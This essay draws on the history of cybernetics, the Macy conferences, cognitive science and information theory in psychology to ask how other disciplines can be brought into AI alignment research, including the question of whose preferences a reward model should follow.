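# Lessons from Cybernetics and Cognitive Science for Bringing Other Disciplines into AI Alignment

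## The two historical fields, AI alignment, and what it means to absorb a discipline

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Much of the work is computer science, but other disciplines have studied intentions and values for far longer, and alignment researchers increasingly borrow from economics, psychology and biology.

Cybernetics and cognitive science were earlier attempts to join many disciplines around one subject. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, spread across the sciences in the 1940s and 1950s and then dispersed. Cognitive science, the study of the mind through psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology, gained a journal, a society and degree programmes from the 1970s on, and psychology came to dominate it. Their histories offer limited evidence about what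 happens when one field takes in the ideas and people of another.

### What alignment researchers do

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, also gave an early statement of the alignment problem. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum production. The factory makes so many unsellable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt, having learned six months too late that production should have stopped. Wiener wanted designers to check that the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire", especially when the machine acts too fast for anyone to step in.

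Researchers now often split AI alignment into two problems. Technical alignment means getting a system to act on a given set of values. Normative alignment means deciding which values those should be, and who gets to decide. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found the split convenient but a little misleading, because each half needs the other. They cite an earlier survey's warning that a computer scientist who doesn't consult philosophers may build in a faulty version of an ethical theory, while a philosopher who doesn't consult computer scientists may produce a theory too abstract to build.

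A common way of training AI systems shows that machine learning alone cannot settle whose preferences a system should follow. A developer pays people to compare pairs of answers and uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs roughly as those people would. The developer then trains the AI system to score well. Suppose the raters disagree about what a chatbot should tell someone who is thinking of cutting off contact with a parent. In one group of 100 raters, 80 prefer answer A to answer B. In another group of 100, only 30 do. The reward model will favour A if the developer hires from the first group and B if the developer hires from the second. With an equal mix, 110 of the 200 prefer A, and a system trained only to score well will give answer A every time, to members of both groups.

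The developer can use machine learning to measure how accurately the reward model predicts the ratings, but not to decide whom to hire, whether 55% should settle the matter, or whether the second group should get a different answer. Economists and political theorists have long worked on questions like these, usually about votes. A prior question, of the kind psychologists ask, is whether a quick choice between two answers measures what a person values at all. McKinlay and colleagues report that people are bad at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers, and that alignment papers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, although the three differ.

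The same review found far more work on learning rewards than on choosing values, and little of the work on choosing values had become a procedure that a developer could follow. Some of that imbalance may come from the search, which covered only papers tagged as computer science in a database, up to November 2023. It would have missed most work published in philosophy journals.

### Two earlier attempts

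Cybernetics grew out of the collaboration between Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that they both believed the best prospects in science lay in a "no-man's land" between the established fields, where mathematicians, engineers and physiologists each had their own name for the same notion and kept repeating one another's work. During the Second World War, Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on predicting the path of an aircraft so that gunners could hit it, and the problem led them to feedback. In a feedback system, the difference between the intended motion and the actual motion becomes a new input, which brings the two closer together. A ship's steering engine works this way, and they argued that a hand reaching for a pencil does too. Wiener's circle settled on the name cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman,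 in 1947, and the Macy conferences of the same years carried its ideas to the social sciences. The founders thought that a mathematician on the team need not be able to run a physiological experiment, but had to be able to understand one, criticize it and propose another.

The psychologist George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive science, dates the field's birth to 11 September 1956 in *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003). That was the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their "logic machine" that day, Noam Chomsky set out his theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of something larger. The field went by several names until 1976,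 when the Sloan Foundation became interested in it and chose "cognitive science". A 1978 report to the foundation said the field's aim was to find out what the mind can represent and compute, and how the brain does it.

| Year | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Cybernetics | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow publish a paper on purpose and feedback |
| 1946–1953 | Cybernetics | The Macy conferences meet |
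| 1948 | Cybernetics | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*, a year after the naming of the field |
| 1956 | Cognitive science | Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists meet at the MIT symposium |
| 1960 | Alignment | Wiener warns about the purposes people put into machines |
| 1964 | Cybernetics | The American Society for Cybernetics begins, and the field fades by the end of the decade |
| 1977 | Cognitive science | The journal *Cognitive Science* begins |
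| 1979 | Cognitive science | Allan Collins, Roger Schank and Don Norman incorporate the Cognitive Science Society |
| About 2015 | Alignment | Papers on value alignment start to appear in earnest, by the count of McKinlay and colleagues |
| 2019 | Alignment | Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell call for social scientists to join the work |

### Cooperating and merging

In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study the same subject, each keeping its own methods and theories. In interdisciplinary work, they combine methods or theories to do something that none could do alone.

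The psychologist Howard Gardner made nearly the same distinction in *The Mind's New Science*, a 1980s history of cognitive science. He described a weak reading of the field, in which the member disciplines cooperate, and a strong one, in which they "blend together into one seamless cognitive science" (quoted in Coltheart, 2023, *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*).

Whether cognitive science failed depends a good deal on which of these its founders wanted. Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, judged it by the strong reading. They examined publication records and teaching, and concluded that it had never matured from a multidisciplinary programme into a coherent interdisciplinary field. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked two of the founders what they had wanted. Norman replied that he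 had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said they had simply thought it would be good to have a journal for the theoretical interactions between AI, psychology and computational linguistics.

Both men were looking back forty years and had just received an article charging their field with failure, so they had some reason to remember the aims as modest. The journal's subtitle is better evidence for their account, since according to Coltheart it has always included the words "a multidisciplinary journal". But Miller, also a founder, wrote that he still found "the original dream of a unified science" irresistible, though he had come to prefer the plural, "cognitive sciences". The founders probably did not all want the same thing.

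The distinction applies to single papers as well as whole fields. Coltheart discusses an early study of what makes sentences hard to understand, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Merrill Garrett and the linguist Thomas Bever. Linguistics supplied the theory of sentence structure, and psychology supplied the experiments, in which people paraphrased sentences or rebuilt them from scrambled words. Philosophy supplied nothing, despite Fodor's involvement. Coltheart calls the paper multidisciplinary, but on the definitions above it is interdisciplinary, because the theory and the experiments depended on each other. A loosely cooperating field can evidently contain closely integrated work, and the authors' departments are a poor guide to which papers are integrated in this way.

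Some members of a discipline also prefer to keep it separate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in a draft *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner* (1986) that Gardner had allowed AI too little autonomy. McCarthy thought AI had a mathematical core, which was the relation between a goal-seeking system and the world it acts in. Much of that relation would be the same for "a man, a dog, a Martian or a computer program", so he saw no reason to tie its study to human psychology.

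### Four ways to absorb a discipline

When people claim that one field has absorbed another discipline, they can mean at least four things:

1. Researchers in the host field cite an outside idea.
2. They use the idea, so that their work would have come out differently without it.
3. The host field changes its practice, meaning what its members accept as a good question, method or result.
4. People trained in the outside discipline join the host field and stay.

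Citations are the easiest of these to count, but they are also the least informative. McKinlay and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers in their first pass cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose account of superintelligence often came up as a reason for doing alignment research. These citations show influence on what people worry about, but they don't show whether any philosophical argument changed how anyone trained or tested a system.

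Cybernetics is the clearest case of a field that has not survived but whose ideas are still in use. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), called it a science that had "dissolved into the others". His example is a book on how neurons encode signals, which would once have passed for a masterwork of biological cybernetics and is now just good neuroscience with some tools from information theory. In 2021 Shalizi added that he had been too optimistic in assuming that ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel were in common use wherever they would help. People in a field can all know an idea and still fail to act on it.

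Psychology is the best example in these histories of a discipline changing its practice. Experimental psychologists in the United States once distrusted any talk of what goes on inside the mind. Gentner credits cognitive science with making it acceptable for them to propose theories of internal mental structures and to build elaborate computational models. AI researchers had a large part in this, and two of the journal's four founders came from AI. Psychologists kept using the models after many of the people who had introduced this approach went elsewhere. AI and computer science's share of submissions to the journal fell by more than half between the early 2000s and the late 2010s.

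The reverse can also happen. A psychologist who joins an AI company and spends ten years running standard machine learning experiments has become a lasting member of the field without bringing any psychology into it.

A field usually needs institutions to keep people. Institutionalisation means acquiring journals, societies, degrees, posts and regular funding that outlast the field's founders, which is the hard part. Cybernetics had an American society from 1964, but the field faded as its leading figures passed on and a less sympathetic generation replaced them, according to the historian Ronald Kline's account, which David Auerbach reviewed in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology.

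### What counts as rigour

A field can cite an outside idea, use it, reorganise itself around it and hire the people who brought it, and the idea can still be wrong. So we need to judge the quality of the work separately from whether the field has absorbed it. Here, work is rigorous when its claims are stated so that they can be shown to be wrong, someone checks its assumptions, and competent critics can find its errors.

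One of Wiener's stories shows that a borrowed idea can meet part of this standard but not the rest. Engineers knew that a steering engine that corrects too sharply overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until it swings wildly and breaks down. If people also control their movements by feedback, some injury ought to produce the same swinging in a patient. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether such a condition existed. He answered at once that it did, and that physicians called it purpose tremor and often found it with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain.

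Wiener took this as a most significant confirmation, and it was some evidence, because Rosenblueth could have said no. But nobody had yet measured the delays and strengths of the supposed loop between nerve and muscle, and two kinds of shaking can look alike without having the same cause. Wiener and Rosenblueth seem to have understood this, since they regarded the paper that followed as a programme for a large body of future experiments.

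Competent critics are harder to find when an idea crosses between fields, because few people know both the idea and the subject it is being applied to. Before the war broke up the group, Rosenblueth ran monthly dinners at Harvard where a speaker read a paper and the others criticised it. The members wanted someone who could judge the mathematics, and Wiener became an active member for this reason. By contrast, Miller recalled that after hours of discussion, the experts on the committee behind the 1978 report became unwilling to judge one another's disciplines, so each summarised his or her own and the editors patched the summaries together. A committee working this way could easily miss a mistake in one field's use of another's ideas.

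Alignment has the same difficulty. McKinlay and colleagues say the main barrier to cooperation is translation between fields. They write that scholars in the humanities struggle to describe a moral hazard in terms engineers can use when building a system, and engineers struggle to describe their systems in terms those scholars can assess.

### What two cases can show

The two histories bear on three questions: why cybernetics dispersed while cognitive science gained institutions, what makes exchange between disciplines work, and what the answers to the first two imply for alignment.

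Two cases can suggest hypotheses about these questions but cannot prove laws. The cases are not independent, since Miller lists Wiener's cybernetics among the developments that surrounded the birth of cognitive science, and much of the early work in both fields happened at MIT and Harvard. They also differ in several ways, including their subject, funding and decade, so a historian who credits any one difference with the outcome has no third field to check against. Alignment also differs from both fields, because its researchers are trying to make particular systems behave well, which is closer to engineering than to a general theory of mind or control.

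Even so, two cases can count against a hypothesis. Cognitive science, for example, had a shared journal and a shared society, but the balance among its disciplines still shifted heavily towards psychology. This counts against the hypothesis that a journal and a society are enough to keep disciplines together.

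## How the cybernetics meetings exchanged ideas, and how guesses became claims

Much of the exchange between disciplines in cybernetics happened at the Macy conferences. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored these ten meetings on feedback between March 1946 and April 1953, nine of them in a New York hotel. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists attended, many of them year after year. Enough of their exchange survives in print and in memoirs for us to follow some arguments from one meeting to the next.

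### Who came, and who got to speak

Frank Fremont-Smith organised the series for the foundation, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired all ten meetings. They began with a core group of 21, including themselves, and also invited guests. In *The Colloquy of Living Things*, a talk published in 1963, McCulloch recalled that there were always two members from any field, so that everyone had at least one listener who understood his shop talk.

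It was a sensible rule, but the organisers didn't keep to it. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a chronology compiled from later histories, lists only one philosopher in the core group, F. S. C. Northrop. He spoke at the first meeting about deriving ethics from science, attracted little interest, and rarely spoke again. At the same meeting, Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann claimed that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist came to any of the ten meetings.

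Guests could become members, but existing members could keep them out. In 1947 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson wanted to admit the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, who had just spoken on child psychiatry. Others found his approach too loose and blocked him, and Erikson was himself uneasy with the talk of machines. The geneticist Max Delbrück came once, in 1948, and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The people who stayed were mostly those who could tolerate this kind of discussion, so their fond accounts may not reflect what others thought of the meetings.

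McCulloch also controlled the order of discussion. *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, 1976) is an interview with Bateson and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had both belonged to the group from the start. Mead said that McCulloch invited people and then kept them from talking, and that he told the physiologist Ralph Gerard to wait until the following year. Bateson remembered that McCulloch had planned the order of the conversation over five years. Bateson still thought McCulloch was a very good chairman because he understood the subject.

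*The slippery cliff* (McCarty, 2022) describes speakers at the meetings who began delivering their papers, until interruptions turned the talks into a general discussion. McCulloch saw several members leave in tears, and remembered one scientist shaking his fist in Mead's face over whether a squirrel knows what a blue jay is saying.

Written proceedings exist only for the last five meetings (Umpleby, 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*). McCulloch called the first five "unpublishable". For those, historians have a summary he circulated after the third meeting, fragments of recordings, and Mead's notes in a private shorthand that nobody else can read. Otherwise they depend on what participants remembered, often decades later. Mead and Bateson, for example, could not agree on whether people at a 1942 preparatory meeting had discussed feedback over lunch or in the sessions.

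### One loop, many subjects

Feedback was the group's original topic, according to the American Society for Cybernetics, and a thermostat gives a simple numerical example. Suppose a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling is set to 20°C, and the room is at 16°C, so the error is 4 degrees. Every minute the thermostat measures the error and changes the temperature by *k* times that amount. With *k* = 0.5, the error halves each minute, from 4 degrees to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the room settles toward 20°C. This is negative feedback, because the correction always works against the error.

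A correction that is too strong overshoots. With *k* = 2.5, the error goes 4, −6, 9, −13.5, which is the wild swinging that engineers knew from steering engines. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it cools a cold room, each step adds to the error. With *k* = 0.5, the error then goes 4, 6, 9, 13.5. This is positive feedback, the mechanism of a vicious circle.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used negative feedback to explain purpose in their 1943 paper. Purpose had long seemed to involve a cause in the future, as when a cat jumps because of a mouse it has not caught yet. A guided missile shows how present causes can be enough, because it steers by measuring the angle between its heading and its target and using that angle to correct its course. Bateson told Brand that this explanation solved a problem unsolved since Aristotle.

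Psychiatrists had cases that looked like the other kind of loop. Milton Erickson, a psychiatrist known for his work on hypnosis, had described a girl whose quarrels and headaches drove her friends away, which led to more quarrels.

For societies, Bateson had his own fieldwork among the Iatmul people of New Guinea, where he had seen rivalries that fed on themselves. He also had a mathematical model of arms races by Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had worked on it while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In its simplest form, two similar nations have armaments *x* and *y*. Each arms faster the stronger its rival is, and slower the more its own weapons drain it:

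*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax*

*dy/dt* = *kx* − *ay*

Here *k* is how strongly each nation reacts to the other, and *a* is what Richardson called fatigue. Adding the two equations shows that the total *x* + *y* grows at the rate *k* − *a*, so the race grows exponentially if *k* is larger than *a* and dies down if it is smaller. Bateson had been wondering why the vicious circles he saw did not all escalate out of control, and negative feedback gave him a possible answer.

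Some of these applications are better than others because they can be tested. Anyone can read the thermostat's setting and measure the room's temperature. A critic with figures on two countries' armaments can estimate *k* and *a* and check whether the arms race follows Richardson's equations. But nobody at the meetings seems to have worked out what quantity a neurosis regulates or how to measure it, and without that almost any persistent behaviour will fit the idea. Bateson was fairly careful. When Brand asked whether he had thought all these troubles were structurally the same, Bateson answered that they were structurally related.

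The social psychologist Kurt Lewin was less careful, or had less time. In Mead's account, he left with the idea that feedback meant telling a group afterwards what had happened in it. He died shortly before the third meeting, and his meaning of the word spread through international conferences. Such a report can be part of a feedback loop if the group's members compare it with their goal and adjust what they do, but most people who ask for "feedback" today mean only the report.

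### Psychoanalysis in front of the mathematicians

Lawrence Kubie, a psychoanalyst and former neurologist, kept bringing psychoanalysis to the meetings, and the mathematicians and physiologists kept attacking it. When he spoke about compulsive repetition in neurosis in 1946, the discussion turned to his use of Freud's "energy". Freud had written as if the mind held a quantity of energy that could build up or be released. Nobody had a way to measure this energy, as physicists can measure theirs in joules, so nobody could show that a psychoanalyst was wrong to say a patient had a lot of it.

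The following year Kubie published a paper against the misuse of quantitative concepts in psychology, which criticized this idea. The meetings may have prompted the paper, but Kubie may already have had doubts, since Bateson, who was there, described him as the first person to see that Freud's energy made no sense. A member who accepted an outsider's criticism still had to work with colleagues who had not heard it. Bateson suspected that the paper nearly got Kubie expelled from the psychoanalytic "church", and said that Kubie never made the point again.

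In 1950 Kubie spoke on language and symbols in neurosis. Walter Pitts, a young mathematician who worked with McCulloch, said he could find no coherent theory in psychoanalysis. Bateson objected that its tenets were not objective, so the critics did not all come from the exact sciences. The next year Rosenblueth argued that a mental event either occurs or does not, and that the idea of an event that leaves a memory but is somehow "unconscious" is nonsense. Pitts added that psychiatrists had to show that their methods were scientific, or make them so.

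Pitts had a fair point, because it was hard to say what observation would count against a psychoanalytic claim. Rosenblueth's argument is weaker. An event can occur without the person being aware of it, so he must also assume that all mental events are conscious, which psychoanalysts deny.

By 1952 Kubie was playing down the theory and presenting himself as a kind of naturalist who observed emotions. This claim was more modest and easier to check. The American Society for Cybernetics judges the shift a defensive reaction to years of criticism, and its chronology records no change of view by Pitts or Rosenblueth.

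The group did better when both sides accepted the same way of checking a claim. McCulloch and Pitts had modeled the brain's neurons as on-off logical switches. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message to the sixth meeting saying that the brain had too few neurons to account for what people can do. This would have damaged the model, and the physiologists were pleased. Then Pitts showed that von Neumann's calculation was invalid, and the debate ended. The debate about the unconscious could not have ended that way, because its two sides had no common method for finding an error.

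### Counterexamples from the field

Mead and Bateson often answered a general claim with a case from another culture. Mead once told Kubie that a sweeping contrast he had drawn did not necessarily hold in other cultures. One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but Kubie carried on much as before.

Some of Mead's examples changed the subject instead. In 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider presented measurements of how far an engineer can distort speech before listeners stop understanding it. Mead asked whether this was a matter of translation, and then what translation is. She said some people see any European language as just one more to learn, but see Japanese or Hawaiian as something quite different. Others added stories from their own travels, and the conversation moved on to the speech of parrots. Mead's question about translation was interesting, but answering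 it would not have changed Licklider's measurements.

The mathematicians frustrated the anthropologists by asking for more data. Bateson hoped that mathematics could become a language for all the disciplines, but Mead complained to Brand that "all you could ever get out of people like Wiener" was that they needed a longer run of data. She thought they refused to look at pattern. The mathematicians were right that statistical prediction needs a long series of measurements, which an anthropologist who has watched a single village for two years may not have. But Bateson was interested in whether each party's response increases or reduces the other's, and an observer can sometimes see that in a single quarrel. That is enough to suggest a feedback loop, but ruling out other explanations takes more cases.

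The clearest changes were in the social scientists' thinking. Mead said the meetings most changed how she thought about mothers and infants. Researchers had put too much weight on differences in babies' temperaments, and she came to see mother and child as a circular system, in which what the child has already learned becomes the stimulus for the mother's next move. Alex Bavelas, who studied small groups, arrived in 1948 as a follower of Lewin and of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive wholes. By 1951 he was running more tightly structured experiments on how group members communicate, using concepts closer to information theory. There is no comparable account of a mathematician revising a model because of something an anthropologist said.

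The sources may exaggerate this imbalance. The chronology of the meetings relies heavily on the historian Steve Heims, whose book *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) deliberately concentrated on the psychologists, psychiatrists, anthropologists and sociologists. He first tried to describe what each had contributed to their discipline's progress, but found much of the work unconvincing as science, some of it with only "a thin scientific veneer", and put the manuscript aside. When he returned to it a few years later, he studied the conversations, and the elite groups whose shared assumptions decide what a field funds and publishes. That approach helps explain how a weakly supported idea can survive among intelligent people. But Heims had trained as a physicist and warned that he had never practised any of these disciplines, so his low opinion of the work is also an outsider's judgement.

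### From "as if" to "is"

In 1950, Gerard opened a meeting with a talk about digital ideas of the nervous system. He complained that the members had started out in an "as if" spirit, in which anyone could offer a silly idea or a stimulating guess, but had then rather suddenly moved to an "is" idiom. In the passage that McCarty quotes, Gerard said they were making much the same statements, but "now saying them as if they were so".

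His reason was that each member was expert in something different, so nobody could tell whether another's statement was a fact or a guess unless the speaker carefully labelled it. Suppose a mathematician says that neurons are switches, meaning that it would be useful to treat them that way. Another mathematician would recognize a modelling assumption, but a psychiatrist may take it for a finding about the brain and repeat it to other psychiatrists as one. A guess can become a claim in this way without anyone lying or being especially careless.

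Gerard thought the group had an even greater responsibility to outsiders, because a credulous audience might trust it on subjects beyond its competence. Popular magazines, including *Time*, had been presenting the group as leaders of a coming fusion of man and machine. Gerard also warned against relying on mathematical models that nobody could test by observation or experiment.

We can't properly check his history, because the "as if" years he described are mostly those of the first five meetings, for which no transcripts exist. He also had a stake in the matter, since he had argued against McCulloch and Pitts from the first meeting that the brain is more analogue than digital. But others came to share his worry. In 1952 Bigelow, an engineer and a founder of the field, told the social scientists that they were falling into a trap by giving in to their fascination with mathematics. Claude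 Shannon soon said something similar about the popularity of his information theory. At the last meeting McCulloch reported strong arguments against his and Pitts's account of how neurons recognise shapes and musical chords, and graciously conceded. He saw this as science working properly, and it was, but a psychiatrist who had accepted the account some years earlier might not have been there to hear him concede.

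### Borrowed authority

Guesses can become claims through misunderstanding, but also because the people making them have something to gain. *How to Be Universal* (Bowker, 1993) examines this second cause among cyberneticians, who claimed to varying degrees between 1943 and 1970 that they were producing a new universal science. It analyses the rhetoric they used to support that claim. In a later preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener described the study of information as "a whole discipline" for the engineer, the physiologist, the psychologist and the sociologist.

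The best-known part of Bowker's analysis is "legitimacy exchange", in which each field cites the other's authority. For example, a psychiatrist might claim that neurosis is a feedback loop and, when colleagues object, point out that engineers have worked out the mathematics of feedback. Meanwhile, an engineer might claim that feedback governs minds as well as machines, and cite the psychiatrist. Each now appears to have independent support, although neither has measured anything about neurosis. The engineers are authorities on the mathematics, but not on whether patients contain such a loop.

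About half of this exchange took place before the conferences began. The 1942 meeting was titled "Cerebral Inhibition", which Bateson called a respectable word for hypnosis. He also said that Kubie, the former neurologist, had made Erickson respectable by putting his own name on joint papers that were really Erickson's. Hypnosis gained standing from its association with neurology, without any new evidence about the brain. The engineers had at least risked being wrong when they predicted purpose tremor.

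Bowker also calls cybernetics a "distributed passage point". The phrase plays on "obligatory passage point", a term from the sociology of science for something everyone must go through to get their work done, such as the only laboratory with a reliable test for a disease. Cyberneticians did roughly the reverse, taking one vocabulary into many fields at once. This made cybernetics as a whole hard to refute. A physiologist who showed that neurons are not switches would not have refuted the cybernetic accounts of the arms race or of the mother with her child.

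Gerard's and Bowker's explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the problem is that listeners can't recognise a guess, careful labels should mostly fix it. But if speakers benefit when listeners mistake guesses for findings, they have little reason to label their guesses.

### Whether loose talk was the point

There is still a good case for letting people speculate at such meetings, and Gerard made part of it in the same remarks. He called the group the most provocative he belonged to and said it had given him more new ideas than any similar experience. Fremont-Smith had opened the first meeting by calling every such group "an experiment". Some ideas are worth hearing long before anyone can defend them, and people who have to prove each remark before making it will not say much to people from five other disciplines.

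In 1951, for example, the physicist Donald MacKay suggested that a machine could learn to generalise from experience if it used random strategies. The statistician Leonard Savage replied that randomness could only make it less efficient. Savage was right about a machine that can already calculate its best move, since mixing in worse moves lowers its average result. But a machine that hasn't yet learned which moves are good has to try some, and trying them at random is a simple way to find out. Programs that learn by trial and error now do this routinely. If the group had admitted only ideas that could immediately survive Savage's objection, it would have rejected MacKay's useful suggestion.

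It's harder to credit the meetings with producing the most famous ideas connected with them. McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943, the same year as the paper on purpose and feedback, and Shannon published his information theory in 1948, two years before he first attended. The conferences did spread these ideas and give people from other fields a valuable chance to argue with their inventors. But Fremont-Smith wanted more than good conversation, and in 1949 he was still appealing for physics and psychology to work together towards a unified science. When McCulloch summed up what the members had agreed on after ten meetings, the most notable thing he could name was that they had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

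Gerard wanted speakers to say when they were guessing, not to stop guessing, and MacKay could have done that without weakening his idea. The group came closest to a solution in 1953, more or less by accident. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who helped edit the proceedings, threatened to resign if anyone published the tenth meeting, because he thought it had so little content. The compromise was to print the papers without the discussion, so that members could speculate freely in the room while readers saw only what the speakers had prepared. The tenth meeting was the last, so the group had no chance to try this again.

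## Information theory in psychology: what happened to a borrowed formalism

Gerard's complaint that guesses had turned into claims was hard to act on at the Macy meetings because so few of the guesses came with numbers. In the same years, psychologists began measuring perception and memory with information theory, which gave them plenty of numbers. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the theory for engineers who sent messages over noisy lines. In psychology it was a borrowed formalism, mathematics developed for one field's problems and applied to another's. Within about twenty years, most psychologists had stopped using it. They published their measurements, so we can see which parts of the borrowing failed and why.

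### What the theory measures

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured how uncertain a receiver is about which message is coming. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Eight equally likely tones each have a probability of 1/8. Since log₂(1/8) is −3, the entropy is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out the tone. What a message means has no effect on the answer.

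On a noisy line, the receiver is still somewhat uncertain after the signal arrives. Shannon therefore defined the information transmitted as

*R* = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x*|*y*)

Here *H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about what the sender sent, and *H*(*x*|*y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the receiver knows what arrived. One of Shannon's examples is a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 you would get by subtracting the errors, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the line garbles half the digits, it transmits no information, because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

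Psychologists replaced the line with a person. Suppose an experimenter plays one of eight tones at random, and a listener names it by number. For the six middle tones, the listener is right 80% of the time, names the next tone up 10% of the time, and names the next tone down 10% of the time. The lowest and highest tones each have only one neighbour, so the listener gets those right 90% of the time.

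When this listener answers "5", the tone was 5 with probability 0.8, and 4 or 6 with probability 0.1 each. That leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. An answer of "1" or "8" leaves 0.47 bits. The average over the eight answers is 0.81 bits, so the listener transmits 3 − 0.81 = 2.19 bits. The listener loses more than a quarter of the information despite being right more than four times in five. Someone who could name four or five tones without error would transmit about as much.

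### Six tones and seven digits

George Miller, later an organiser of cognitive science, gathered the results of many experiments like this. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes one in which Irwin Pollack asked people to identify tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second by number, and told them the right answer each time. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. With 14 tones the input was 3.8 bits, but listeners transmitted only about 2.5, which corresponds to roughly six tones. Miller called this ceiling the listener's channel capacity.

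The ceiling hardly moved when Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20. If the limit were in the ear, spreading the tones further apart should have made them easier to identify. Listeners who could name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not name all ten in a single series. Other researchers found ceilings of 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a scale. The ceilings Miller collected averaged 2.6 bits. He admitted that he couldn't explain how people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones.

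This comparison would have been hard to make without bits. Nobody can say whether an error of three decibels is larger than an error of three grams of salt. Bits do not depend on the unit of measurement, and Miller presented this as one of the main advantages of the new theory.

He then applied the same idea to memory. People can repeat back about seven random decimal digits. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23 bits. If memory holds a fixed number of bits, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits and only two or three words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. J. R. M. Hayes tested this prediction.

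| Material | Bits per item | Span if memory holds 23 bits | Span observed | Bits in the observed span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | about 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 (the starting figure) | about 7 | 23 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | about 5 | 50 |

People could remember nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, or five words, which carry 50, so memory can't have a fixed capacity in bits. The number of items varied much less than the number of bits. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and found that the information people retained rose almost in proportion to the information in each item. Miller concluded that the limit on judging a single tone is in bits, while the limit on memory is in "chunks", his word for familiar units such as a digit or a word.

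An experiment by Sidney Smith makes it unlikely that binary digits are simply unusually hard to remember, which would have made Hayes's result weak evidence about capacity. Smith could remember 12 octal digits, which run from 0 to 7. He drilled himself to hear binary digits in threes and rename each group as an octal digit, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. He could then repeat back 36 binary digits, and about 40 with groups of four or five. Each binary digit still carried one bit, so if memory were limited by the number of bits, he should have been able to recall far fewer.

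The idea of a chunk also has a weakness, which Miller acknowledged. Hayes's five words could equally be described as about 15 speech sounds, and the theory has no rule for which to count. The failed hypothesis about bits was more precise than its replacement, because anyone can calculate the bits in a random word before the experiment begins. A psychologist often has to work out the chunks from what people recalled, and could explain away an awkward result by regrouping the items.

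The limits on judgement and memory both came out near seven, but Miller suspected a coincidence and thought it a "fundamental mistake" to treat them as one process on that basis. His number has become much better known than this warning. Decades later, the review *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* (Harré, 2021) still suggested that Miller's span of judgement is what we would now call working memory.

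### Shannon's warning

By the mid-1950s information theory was fashionable. A long feature in *Fortune* magazine in December 1953 opened by comparing it to relativity and quantum theory. According to *TMI*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, Shannon had read a draft and asked for something more modest, but the comparison stayed in. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology and psychology.

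Shannon (1956) replied with a short editorial, *The Bandwagon*. He believed that many of information theory's concepts would be useful to psychologists, and said some results were already promising. But he wrote that the core of the theory is a branch of mathematics, which can't establish anything about people by itself. Applying it elsewhere was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain", and would take slow, tedious work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, whether a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder is an experimental question, which researchers have to test in a wide variety of situations.

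The memory experiments did what Shannon was asking for, but a lot of other work did not. John Pierce, who wrote a 1961 introduction to information theory, had read widely on its use in psychology and dismissed much of this work as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology*, 2016). For instance, the claim that anxiety adds "noise" to thinking is not yet specific enough for an experiment to contradict.

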